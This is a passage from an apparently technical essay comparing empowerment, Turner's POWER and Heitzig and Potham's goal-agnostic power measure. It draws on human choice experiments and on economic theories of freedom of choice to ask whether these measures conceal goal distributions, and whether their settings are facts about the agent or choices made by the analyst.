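This gives 2 for the sure room and 4 × (1/2)^ℓ for the spread room. The rooms tie at ℓ = 1, with the sure room scoring higher above that value and the spread room below it. Despite its name, the measure isn't a channel capacity. The sum has the same form as the one inside Heitzig and Potham's logarithm, with ℓ in place of ζ.

The adjustable measure fitted 50 participants best and predicted more than 80 per cent of their choices. A plain count of the actions, whether or not they led to different places, fitted another 17 best. The remaining four needed a model with a separate value for each room. Two thirds of the 50 had an ℓ below 1 and so favoured possible reach, while the other third favoured certain reach. None had an ℓ of exactly 1, the value that maximises expected reward.

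People who reported feeling more in control of their lives tended to have a lower ℓ, although the researchers say this link needs more data. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a fuller account of the theory, describes two experiments in which participants prepared to seek rewards or avoid punishments. The measure predicted their preferences in both.

The experimenters set the goal distribution themselves, so the study can't reveal a hidden one. It does show that a goal distribution alone doesn't determine which situations people prefer. Everyone faced the same equally likely coin locations, yet people differed systematically in which rooms they preferred. When outcomes are uncertain, ranking situations also requires a rule for comparing a few sure successes with many possible ones.

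Whether a goal-based measure agrees with empowerment can depend on that rule. Squaring the attainments ranked the Middle room last, as empowerment does, but any exponent between 0 and 1 would rank it first.

Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1 because one of their axioms states that power rises when some attainment moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Most of the 50 participants had the opposite preference. A robot that used Heitzig and Potham's suggested value of 2 would prefer the sure room for people who would choose the spread room themselves. This is a reason to treat the exponent as a choice and not as part of what power means, although the experiment doesn't show that those people are right to prefer the spread room.

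### An information bonus or a range of possible values

An earlier paper, *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022), directly compared an information-based account of people's choices with a goal-based one. In its experiment, 120 people chose between gambling rooms with two slot machines each. The machines paid out red, green or blue tokens with known probabilities. The value of each colour changed from round to round, and players learned the new values only after choosing a room. In some rooms they could choose freely between the machines, while in others the computer alternated between them.

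One model of the players' choices added a bonus for rooms whose machines had very different colour probabilities. It measured the difference with an information distance that equals the mutual information between machine and colour if a player uses each machine half the time, so the bonus is a form of effective empowerment. A competing model assumed each colour could be worth anything from a loss of $3 to a gain of $3, found the better machine for each combination of values, and averaged the results. This is close to POWER with an even distribution over rewards.

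The model that averaged over possible values fitted the choices better than both the information model and a model that ignored the differences between machines. An increase in information distance attracted players more when it also let them avoid a colour completely, which is useful if that colour turns out to cost money. This may explain the better fit, although the effect was significant only when players could choose freely in the room with the larger distance.

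The result has some weaknesses. Neither model predicted that players would also avoid rooms with identical machines when the computer did the choosing. Liljeholm suggests they may have disliked the identical machines themselves, or the slightly less predictable outcomes in those rooms. The averaging model earned the most in simulations, but those simulations drew token values evenly from the same range the model assumed.

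The experiment is evidence that people who seem to value control for its own sake may be preparing for goals they don't have yet. It can't show that the information formula contains the same goals. Choices can separate the two models only if the models value some rooms differently, so the information bonus isn't equivalent to the average over those token values.

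## Comparisons that no setting reverses, and what counting adds

Some pairs of states have an order that holds for every goal, because anything an agent could achieve from one it could also achieve from the other. Empowerment never ranks such a pair the wrong way round. But it also ranks many other pairs by counting outcomes, which requires an assumption about how those outcomes compare.

### When one state can do everything another can

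In two steps, a robot at the centre of the nine-tile floor can reach every tile, and a robot in the south-west corner can reach six. Whatever reward each tile has, the best of all nine is at least as good as the best of those six. In general, write R(s) for the reachable set of state s. If R(s₂) is contained in R(s₁), then for every reward function r

max of r over R(s₂) ≤ max of r over R(s₁)

This holds for each reward function, so it also holds for the average over any goal distribution. Empowerment orders the states the same way, because a set has at least as many members as any set it contains. This ordering is called *inclusion*.

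The centre also has more empowerment than the corner at one step, but neither reachable set contains the other, so enough weight on the corner tile could reverse their order.

The floor has 36 pairs of starting tiles:

| Steps | Pairs with different empowerment | Of these, pairs ordered by inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At one step, every ranking depends on counting. At two steps, inclusion ranks only the pairs that involve the centre. At three steps, a robot in a corner can reach every tile except the opposite corner, and a robot anywhere else can reach all nine, so inclusion accounts for every difference.

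### Uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, we compare sets of probability distributions over outcomes. Let P(s) be the set of distributions an agent can produce from s, including by choosing between plans at random. If P(s₁) contains P(s₂), then for every reward function, the best expected reward from s₁ is at least as high as from s₂.

Capacity follows the same order. An agent at s₁ can copy each skill in the best source at s₂, randomizing where necessary, so the outcome reveals as much about the chosen skill as it would at s₂. Randomizing only adds noise between the choice of skill and the outcome, so it can't raise the capacity of s₁ above what the plans available there already allow.

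The converse holds for goals. Suppose that s₂ allows some distribution p* that isn't in P(s₁). P(s₁) contains every mixture of its members, so it is convex, and with finitely many plans it is also closed. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can then separate p* from the whole of P(s₁). Algebraically, there is a list of numbers r, one for each outcome, such that

Σ p*(y) r(y) > Σ p(y) r(y) for every p in P(s₁)

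Those numbers are a reward function under which an agent is strictly better off in s₂. Therefore, s₁ ranks at least as high as s₂ under every reward function exactly when P(s₁) contains P(s₂).

None of the Low, Middle and High rooms includes all the options of another, so empowerment could rank them in a way that no goal distribution would. A dial that ran from 0 to 1 would include the options of all three, and its empowerment of 1 bit is higher than any of theirs.

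Even when inclusion holds, empowerment may not rise when an agent's options improve. Suppose a light can turn red, green or blue. Button 1 makes it red or blue with equal probability, and button 2 makes it green or blue with equal probability. Together they give 0.5 bits of empowerment. Suppose a third button is added that makes the light blue seven times in eight and otherwise red or green with equal probability. The best available chance of blue rises from 1/2 to 7/8, so any agent that might want blue is better off. But empowerment stays at 0.5 bits, because the distribution over buttons that achieves it gives button 3 zero probability.

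POWER needs a stricter kind of inclusion because it counts rewards at every step. Turner and colleagues write an agent's optimal value as the largest total of reward times discounted visits that any of its policies can produce. The same two proofs work for these patterns of discounted visits once the starting visit is left out. In the fork and corridor example, suppose the fork's two dead ends are among the corridor's three. The corridor then includes the fork if only the state after two steps matters, but not under POWER at any discount factor below 1, because every route from the corridor passes through the intermediate room. An agent that dislikes that room enough is better off at the fork.

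### Which settings preserve inclusion

In a deterministic world, if R(s₂) is contained in R(s₁) at a horizon of n steps, it is also contained at every longer horizon. The states an agent can reach in n + 1 steps are those one step from a state it can reach in n. Any state one step from R(s₂) is therefore also one step from R(s₁), and the same argument applies to each further step.

A coarser sensor preserves it too, because such a sensor gives one reading for each exact state. Any reading the agent can produce from s₂ therefore comes from a state it can also reach from s₁. Together, these proofs show that if one state's reachable set contains another's, no such sensor or longer horizon can reverse their order, though the two can still become equal.

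The first proof, however, requires exact states. After one step, two agents may both be able to reach only the kitchen, one beside the door and the other in a far corner. A sensor that reports only the room gives them the same set of readings, but after another step only the agent by the door can be in the study.

A shorter horizon can reverse the order, as it does for the corridor and the fork.

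Removing actions can also destroy inclusion. Suppose that state 1 leads to x by action a and to y by action b, while state 2 leads only to x, by action c. State 1 includes state 2. Without action a, state 1 leads only to y, so neither state includes the other, and an agent that wants x should now choose state 2. With four actions, the order by empowerment can reverse as well:

| Action | From state 1 | From state 2 |
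|---|---|---|
| a | x | x |
| b | y | x |
| c | z | x |
| d | z | y |

With all four actions available, state 1 can lead to x, y or z, and state 2 only to x or y. If only actions c and d remain, state 1 always leads to z and has 0 bits of empowerment, while state 2 still has 1 bit.

A finer sensor can also reverse a comparison. In the building with a kitchen and a study, an agent might be able to reach one spot in each room from one state and all four kitchen spots from another. If the sensor reports only the room, the readings reachable from the first state include those reachable from the second. If it reports the exact spot, the first state has less empowerment because only two readings are reachable from it, compared with four from the second.

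### From inclusion to counting

Economists who study freedom of choice have worked on the same problem. They compare *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person will later choose one. In a deterministic world, a reachable set is a menu of outcomes. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, ranks one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have, and better under at least one. If every preference is possible, this rule is the same as inclusion, which ranks one menu above another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more. With five options in total, inclusion leaves 61 per cent of the pairs of menus unranked.

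Ruling out some preferences allows more pairs of menus to be ranked, even without probabilities for those that remain. Foster's example is a film fan who loves dance scenes and hates fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. The fan's two rankings of four films are exact opposites. In either mood, a menu with the best dance film and the best fight film beats a menu with the two films in between, even though the menus have no film in common.

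To rank every pair without information about preferences, something has to replace it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three conditions are enough to force simple counting:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change their order.

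By the first condition, {a} and {b} tie. By the third, adding the same options to both menus preserves the tie, so swapping one option for another never changes a menu's rank. A series of swaps turns any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of one size tie. By the second and third conditions, an extra option always raises a menu's rank. Larger menus therefore rank above smaller ones, as they do under empowerment in a deterministic world.

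The first condition is the assumption that no outcome is favoured in advance. Foster shows how much depends on it by weakening the other two conditions, so that an extra option must not make a menu worse, and adding the same option to two menus must not reverse their order. The only possible rankings then count options up to some ceiling and treat all menus with at least that many options as tied. A ceiling of one makes every menu equal, and a ceiling as high as the total number of options gives ordinary counting.

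Exchangeable goal distributions produce exactly the family of rankings that Foster's conditions allow, even though those conditions don't mention probability. Under such a distribution, only the number of outcomes matters. Each extra outcome adds no more to the average best reward than the one before it, so once one adds nothing, no later one does. Any ceiling k is possible, because if the goal is to avoid k − 1 randomly chosen outcomes, an agent with k outcomes can always do so, but an agent with fewer might not. The earlier goal of avoiding one random tile has a ceiling of two, and aiming for one random tile has the highest ceiling.

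The third condition also assumes that no outcomes are near-substitutes. Suppose that rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they have a correlation of 0.5 for spots in the same room and are independent for spots in different rooms. A kitchen spot and a study spot are equally good on their own. Adding a second kitchen spot to each gives an average best reward of 0.40 for the two kitchen spots and 0.56 for the mixed pair, which breaks the tie and violates the condition. Empowerment avoids this in a deterministic world only because its sensor either fully distinguishes two states or does not distinguish them at all.

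### Many sets of goals for one ranking

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who value options because they don't yet know what they will want. The theorem applies to any complete and consistent ranking of menus drawn from a finite list of options, provided that it meets two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- If adding the options in B to menu A brings no gain, adding them still brings no gain after other options have joined A.

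Any such ranking can be written as a sum over possible future tastes:

value of A = Σ over tastes t of [max over x in A of u_t(x)]

where u_t(x) is the value of option x to a person with taste t. Conversely, every sum of this form meets both conditions. Nehring (1999) later gave a simpler proof.

Counting meets both conditions, since adding a reachable outcome always increases the count. One suitable set of tastes has one taste for each outcome, which assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to the rest. The sum over these tastes is then k, the number of reachable outcomes. This is the familiar goal of reaching one randomly chosen target.

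However, even the exact number of bits doesn't determine the tastes. Independent Gumbel rewards reproduce log₂ k up to a constant, but with three outcomes, so do six much simpler tastes. Three of them, one for each outcome, are satisfied when that outcome is reachable and are worth 0.585 each. The other three, one for each pair of outcomes, are satisfied when either outcome in the pair is reachable and are worth 0.415 each. The satisfied tastes add up to 1.415 with one reachable outcome, 2.415 with two and 3 with three, which is log₂ k plus 1.415 in each case.

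The probabilities aren't unique either. Three targets could each have a probability of 1/3 and a reward of 3, or they could have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and rewards of 2, 4 and 4. Each target contributes 1 to the average in both cases, so the two assignments rank every menu identically. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) makes the general point that representations of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have.

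In deterministic worlds, many goal distributions fit empowerment's ranking, including some with very unequal probabilities, so it is misleading to speak of "the" prior concealed in empowerment. These distributions must all give every outcome on a particular list the same average reward, because counting options ranks all one-option menus equally. The ranking does not determine how likely each goal is or how much is at stake.

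The ranking claim is that some goal distribution reproduces the order empowerment gives under a particular setting. Kreps's theorem also makes this claim less informative, because any ranking of menus that meets the two conditions has such a distribution, whether or not anyone had goals in mind. The substitution claim is stronger because it requires one rule that works across settings.

Economists have identified the probabilities by using more evidence. Sadowski's later paper, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), lets choices among menus depend on observable circumstances and gives the exact condition under which beliefs about tastes are unique. Ahn and Sarver add data on what people later choose from their menus, which identifies the probability and strength of each taste. Empowerment provides no comparable evidence, because no agent has to act on its source distribution.

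Under uncertainty, empowerment can violate Kreps's second condition. To the earlier example with three buttons, we can add button 4, which makes the light red or green with equal probability.

| Buttons available | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 bits |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.58 bits |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.72 bits |

Button 3 adds nothing to buttons 1 and 2, but it adds 0.14 bits once button 4 is also available. Buttons 3 and 4 are useful together because button 3 nearly always produces blue and button 4 never does.

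No sum over tastes can behave this way. If button 3 adds nothing to buttons 1 and 2, then for every taste one of those two is at least as good as button 3, so button 3 still adds nothing after button 4 is added. This result is stronger than the one from the three rooms, which assumed that agents maximise expected reward. Here the buttons can have any values under each taste, including values that reflect a preference for certainty. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the form of Kreps's sum, since a button's value for each goal is its chance of success raised to a fixed power. Squaring those chances gave the same ranking as empowerment in the three rooms, but no exponent can match empowerment's ranking of these buttons.

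The empowerment ranking can still be reproduced by a pessimistic agent, which values each set of options by its best option under the worst of several possible tastes. Gorno and Natenzon proved in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that such an agent can reproduce any ranking that meets Kreps's first condition. For empowerment, we can give the agent one taste for each set B of buttons, which values every button in B at B's empowerment and every other button at the empowerment of the full set. The worst-case value of having buttons A then equals A's empowerment. But these tastes are built from the empowerment scores, so the fit is no evidence that empowerment contains a view about goals.

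### Bad, awful and dismal options

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. In an example that Foster takes from Sen's work, the options on one menu are great, terrific and wonderful, and those on another are bad, awful and dismal. Everybody prefers every option on the first menu to any on the second, but counting ranks the menus equal. Similarly, a robot that can reach three charging points has the same empowerment as one that can reach three pits.

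One reply is to give each option a positive weight and add up the weights. Foster suggests this as a generalisation of Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that drops the first condition. It corresponds to a single-target goal distribution with unequal probabilities. If a great option has weight 10 and a bad one has weight 1, a great option outranks three bad ones, but eleven bad ones outrank it, which few people would accept.

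Foster's own proposal avoids this by scoring a menu on how many options, on or off the menu, it makes unnecessary. An option is unnecessary if something on the menu is at least as good, whatever preference the person turns out to have. In the example, the great option alone scores 4, because it makes itself and all three bad options unnecessary, while the three bad options together score 3. The score is the number of options on the menu if every preference is possible, and it ranks menus by their best option if only one preference is possible.

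Other economists consider both the quality of the options and their number. One rule ranks a menu above another only if its best option is at least as good, it has at least as many options, and it is better in at least one of these respects. Foster reports that with five options and no ties in preference, this rule leaves about 10 per cent of comparisons unranked. A stricter rule from Sen requires each option on the lower-ranked menu to be matched with its own option on the higher-ranked menu that is at least as good. It leaves about 15 per cent unranked.

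The proposal closest to POWER came from Kenneth Arrow, who gave each possible preference a utility function and a probability, then averaged the utility of the best available option. Foster points out that this also reduces to counting if all preferences are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats. He takes this as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. On the nine-tile floor, if preferences have no ties, the average utility after two steps is 8.57 from a corner, 8.75 from the middle of a side and 9 from the centre, which is ten times the average for independent uniform rewards in each case.

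All these replies use information about preferences, which Pattanaik and Xu deliberately left out. Their subject was the value of freedom in itself, apart from what people do with it. Foster accepts that if we know nothing about the options except that they differ, we can do little but count them. That defence of counting works better for a robot that has to explore before anyone gives it a task than for one whose designers already know where the pits are.

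Freedom may also have a value that no average over goals can capture. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten, and losing that option would be a real loss even to someone who would never take it. POWER doesn't measure this loss if the goal is certain and depends only on whether the person eats, because the best available result is the same with or without the unused option. Empowerment falls when the option disappears, so it may be a better guide to this kind of freedom. But Sen thought the options still had to be judged even if freedom is valued for its own sake, and in the same lecture he called the problem of weighing one capability against another "inescapably evaluational".

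## Whether the settings are facts about the agent or choices of the analyst

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defend empowerment on the grounds that nobody chose an animal's eyes and muscles in order to favour one outcome over another. If the sensors and actuators (the parts that act, such as muscles or motors) belong to the body, empowerment is a fact about that body in its surroundings and doesn't depend on an analyst's opinion about goals. This argument works better for some settings than for others, because a body can have several horizons and several sensors.

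### The body as the source of the settings

The 2005 companion paper follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals naturally see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore define what an agent does solely by what it perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, although it would add to a score based on the surgeon's instruments.

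Klyubin and colleagues (2008) suggest imagining an agent without its controller, as an "empty shell", and asking what the shell could do and sense. They call the result an intrinsic property of the loop between the agent's actions and perceptions. By "universal" they mean that the definition is the same for every agent, though the scores can differ. A dark cave may offer a bat many options and a pigeon very few, and on this view both scores are correct.

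This defence is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness when the agent's body allows only one candidate for a setting. For a thermostat with one thermometer and one switch, the analyst has little to decide about the sensor or the actions. But the defence concerns where a setting comes from, so it doesn't address the substitution claim, which is about the setting's effect on the ranking.

### Settings that the body leaves open

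A robot might have a planner that looks one step ahead and a battery that lasts for three steps. Both are facts about the machine, and either could set the horizon. In the earlier world, where an agent can reach four rooms in one step from A or eight rooms after three steps from B, A ranks first under the planner's horizon and B ranks first under the battery's. Klyubin and colleagues prefer a limited horizon because it gives the agent swift feedback about its present state. This is a reason to keep n small, but it doesn't determine the value of n.

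One machine can also contain several sensors in sequence. Suppose a robot's camera shows exactly which spot the robot is on, and a recognition program then reduces the image to "kitchen" or "study", the only information the rest of the robot uses. In the earlier building with four spots in each room, A (with all four kitchen spots in reach) ranks above B (with one spot in each room) if empowerment is measured at the camera, but below B if it is measured at the program's output. Both measurements are taken inside the same body, so the body doesn't determine which ranks higher.

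It is reasonable to say that sensing ends at the last stage, since only what reaches the controller can affect what the robot does. But the empty shell in the thought experiment has no controller to show where that stage is.

Scoring each starting tile separately also requires someone to know which tile the robot is on. Klyubin and colleagues call this "objective" information, and contrast it with a "subjective" version that uses only the agent's own sensory history. The two versions agree if the sensors show the full state. Otherwise, the objective score relies on information that the agent doesn't have, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 paper's rejection of a "god's eye view".

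An agent that can change its own sensors is a harder case. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe two ways for an agent to gain empowerment, changing its sensors and moving somewhere better. For example, the robot on the nine-tile floor might be able to switch its lens between reading its column and reading its row. With the lens fixed on columns, the middle tile on the north side ranks above the middle tile on the west side, and with the lens fixed on rows, the order reverses. If the robot can set the lens as it moves, it has five possible readings from either tile, so the two tiles tie at 2.32 bits.

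The switch also adds control unrelated to the floor. A robot bolted to one tile has 0 bits of empowerment with either lens, but 1 bit if it can switch between them. If it could put a screen in front of its camera and show itself any of 1,024 pictures, it would have 10 bits, compared with 3.17 for a robot that can reach every tile. These bits count under the original definition because the robot controls what it will sense. Anyone who finds this absurd has to rule either that pictures on the screen don't count as outcomes or that the sensor must stay as it was at the start. The first rule is a judgement about what matters, and the second favours whatever the sensor happened to record originally.

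### Turner's defence and the reply about the interface

Critics have made a similar charge against POWER. POWER uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a list of states, a list of actions and a transition rule. A commenter called Ofer objected that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the list of states. If a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the model includes the blog, every state has the same POWER, as with an action log. Turner answered the objection in a 2021 post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which also appears on Turner's site as *MDPs are not subjective*.

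Turner once accepted this objection, but came to think that the agent's architecture and the world's dynamics fix the model. The post's example is the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions, a patient agent should avoid the ghost that ends the game, because "game over" is a single dead end. Someone could claim that this dead end is really five googolplex different states, an enormous number, in which case most reward functions would favour dying. Turner replies that this claim about the machine is testable and false. The agent receives the game in a definite form, such as screen images, and once a programmer has fixed that form, anyone can check how many game-over states it distinguishes.

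Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, agreed with its conclusion but not its argument. If the form of the inputs and outputs determines the model, Shimi wrote, "the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". An engineer could encode Pac-Man with only three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Moving away from the ghost then leads to a single final state, just as moving towards it does, so it no longer keeps more options open.

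Turner answered that the agent's architecture is an empirical matter. To predict behaviour, a forecaster can consider each encoding that the builders might use, choose a goal distribution for each, and see what the theory predicts. Turner thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would. Shimi expected something similar, reasoning that a useful model has to be simple enough to work with and detailed enough for the agent to perform well, and that models meeting both requirements are probably much alike.

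Turner is right about a machine that already exists, because an analyst can inspect its encoding, but Shimi's point applies to machines that nobody has built yet. It applies even more to people and animals, since an analyst can't look up the states that a person uses.

Neither of them shows that an encoding is neutral about goals. In the same discussion, Turner pointed out that the state and action representations determine which reward functions anyone can express. So if each state in the encoding gets an independent reward, changing the encoding also changes the goal distribution.

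### Giving simple goals more weight

In the same thread, Ofer proposed changing the goal distribution instead, by weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it. This would probably favour functions with short descriptions. A standard way to favour them is to give a function whose shortest description is L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The unread blog would then probably matter less, for the same reason as the action log.

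Turner replied that POWER already allows any bounded goal distribution, including one that favours simplicity. But Turner doubted that favouring simplicity would have the effect Ofer wanted, because many goals about the record are simple too. Ofer answered that these simple goals are very few compared with all the possible goals about the record.

The effect of simplicity weighting also depends on the language used to describe the goals. In the building with two rooms, suppose each possible goal is to be in a particular room or on a particular spot. One language uses 1 bit to name a room and 2 more to pick a spot in it. Another gives each of the eight spots a 3-bit number and describes a room by listing its four spots, which takes 12 bits.

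| Language | Weight of each room goal | Weight of each spot goal | Total weight attainable from A | Total weight attainable from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names rooms first | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| Numbers the spots | 1/4096 | 1/8 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Both languages favour simple goals, but the first ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B.

A well-known theorem shows that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a number of bits fixed for that pair of languages. But each extra bit halves the weight. The shortest descriptions of a room in the two languages in the table differ by 11 bits, which changes the room's weight by a factor of 2,048.

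Simplicity weighting improves on treating every state alike, since ordinary languages have short names for kitchens and none for arbitrary collections of locations. But those names exist because people care about kitchens, so a weighting based on them already includes knowledge about people's goals.

### Conclusions that hold for most relabellings

The 2021 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues avoids committing to any one goal distribution. A distribution's *orbit* is the set of all distributions produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. State A has at least as much POWER as state B "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions rank A above B as rank B above A.

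The proof pairs versions of the goals. An option is worthwhile if it is strictly the best one for some reward function. Suppose that, after swapping some labels, the options at one state include a copy of all the worthwhile options at another. The same swap then turns any version that favours the second state into one that favours the first. Different versions have different partners, so at least as many versions favour the first state as favour the second.

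On the nine-tile floor, a short-sighted robot cares only about its next tile. It can reach three tiles from the south-west corner and five from the centre, and two tiles are reachable from both. If the goal is a single tile, there are nine possible goals. The centre is better for three of them, the corner is better only when the goal is the corner itself, and the two positions tie for the other five. If one tile instead has half the weight and the other eight share the rest, the centre is better in eight of the nine cases and the corner in one.

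This is more general than a calculation that assumes an exchangeable distribution, because it applies to every distribution, including lopsided ones. The goal of being in the south-west corner is still a counterexample to ranking the centre first, but it is only one of nine versions of the goal.

The vote gives every version the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others. If the only charging point is in the south-west corner, the owner may well choose the one version that favours that corner. The argument also assumes that if people might specify one goal, they might specify any shuffled version of it. Turner later called this unrealistic, because designers reward features that an agent can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man. Few people would want a shuffled version that awards those points for arbitrary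 screens.

Each vote also compares only two states. The versions that rank state A above state B may not be the same ones that rank B above C, so most versions may rank the states differently from the combined ranking.

Higher POWER at a state also does not mean that most goals lead an agent there. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state offers more final destinations, but an agent that wants a destination available from both states gets there sooner through the second.

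Most importantly for the question of hidden goals, shuffling moves rewards around a list of states that somebody has already drawn up. In the two-room building, with a single target as the goal, the comparison between A and B depends on that list. If it contains the eight spots, A is better in three versions, B is better in one, and they tie in four. If it contains the two rooms, B is better in one version and they tie in the other. Most relabellings that make any difference favour A with the first list and B with the second. The permutation argument removes the need to choose how much weight each outcome gets, but somebody still has to choose the outcomes.

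### The five settings judged separately

The description and substitution claims separate one setting from another, but the ranking claim doesn't, because it holds for all settings in deterministic worlds and can fail for any of them when outcomes are uncertain.

| Setting | What someone could measure in the agent | What the analyst still decides | Can it replace a change of goal distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
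| Horizon | Planning depth, battery life | Which of these to use | Yes in deterministic worlds, if goals include deadlines |
| Open or closed loop | Whether it can act on new observations | Very little | No, if the goals treat outcomes alike |
| Actions | Possible forces and how fast they can change | Which ones to leave out | Sometimes, if the list omits real abilities |
| Sensor | What each part of the body records | Which part to read | Yes, in deterministic worlds |
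| Coarse-graining | Actual noise and resolution | Bins, units and added noise | Yes, in deterministic worlds |

The claim that the settings describe the agent is most convincing for the choice between open and closed loop. An engineer can test which one applies by changing something in front of a machine and seeing whether its next action changes. The result may move a state up or down the ranking, but that move reflects what the agent can do.

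An engineer can test a motor's range of forces in the same way, so a complete list of actions also describes the agent, but a list shortened to save time reflects the analyst's choice. The effect of shortening it on the ranking depends on whether anyone wants the outcomes that only the dropped actions can produce.

Measurement gives several possible horizons, and the choice among them depends on when the outcome matters. For a delivery robot with an hour of battery life and a parcel due in ten minutes, a ten-minute horizon is better justified than an hour-long one, but that justification comes from the robot's task.

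The claim that the settings describe the agent is hardest to defend for sensors and coarse-graining. If measurement shows that a robot can't tell two spots apart, merging them describes the robot. But if the robot can tell them apart, measurement can't show that they should count as two outcomes, because that depends on whether the difference matters to anyone.

A sensor can also leave out outcomes that matter. Someone might post a letter to either of two friends and never learn whether it arrived. If the sensor covers only what this person later perceives, the choice of friend adds nothing to their empowerment, although reaching that friend may have been their reason for writing. The embodiment defence is right about what the person can perceive, but people also have goals about things they will never perceive.

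### Naming the goals

Some researchers put goals into the measure openly, as Volpi and Polani do with *goal-directed empowerment*, which combines empowerment with a task that somebody specifies. As a simple illustration of how a task can change the measure, we can count only the outcomes from which the agent can still complete it. Suppose the robot on the nine-tile floor has to be in the north-east corner after four steps. We count the tiles it can reach in two steps from which it can get to that corner in two more. There are six such tiles from the centre and six from the north-east corner (2.58 bits), but only three from the south-west corner (1.58 bits). Ordinary two-step empowerment ranks the centre above both corners and scores the corners equally.

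The destination is now explicit, but the analyst still chose to look two steps ahead, to distinguish individual tiles, and to treat all useful tiles as equally valuable.

Heitzig and Potham use a list of goals instead of a single goal, and define a goal as a set of states in which the person has what they want. Every state must belong to at least one goal on the list, a condition they call *coverage*. Under a second condition, *neutrality*, power depends only on how well the person can attain the listed goals, regardless of which goal is which. The robot has no information about what any person actually wants and does not infer it.

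They describe this approach as goal-agnostic, which is accurate about individual people. The list itself still matters, because coverage allows very different lists. Suppose that A and B are two places in a hallway outside the kitchen and study, with the same spots in reach as before. One goal, "be in the hallway", covers both starting points. With little discounting, their measure gives:

| Other goals on the list | Power at A | Power at B |
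|---|---|---|
| Be on a particular spot (eight goals) | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Be in a particular room (two goals) | 1.00 bit | 1.58 bits |

Including every possible goal doesn't avoid the problem, because the list still depends on how finely the model divides the world. If each set of spots is a goal, which the agent achieves by reaching any spot in the set, there are 256 goals, counting the empty set. The agent can achieve 240 of them from A and 192 from B. If the model distinguishes only the two rooms, there are four goals, and the agent can achieve two from A and three from B.

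Heitzig and Potham recognise this risk. They call for independent critics to test the whole approach, including the model's level of detail and the choice of potential goals, because convenient but inaccurate choices could lead to wishful thinking.

Their approach also has settings that empowerment lacks. Empowerment considers an empty shell, whereas their measure includes a model of how well people choose. In one of their examples, a robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is roughly

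k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the intended option, and ζ is the exponent that rewards reliable success. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot offers about 19 options. With ζ = 1.5 it offers about 38. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. Taking human mistakes into account is a real advantage, but here a modest change in ζ doubles the size of the menu, and no measurement of the person's body or abilities would determine ζ.

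An analyst who names the goals is still choosing them, but other people can see the choice and object to it. For example, if a household robot's list contains rooms but no specific spots within them, a tenant can point out that they need to reach the seat by the window. The tenant would have a harder time noticing the same omission in the width of a sensor's bins. The analyst can also try several lists and report which rankings hold under all of them.

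Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot designed to learn about the people it helps could replace the equal weights on goals with a prior that it updates as it observes a person. The measure would then contain an explicit goal distribution that evidence about that person could correct.
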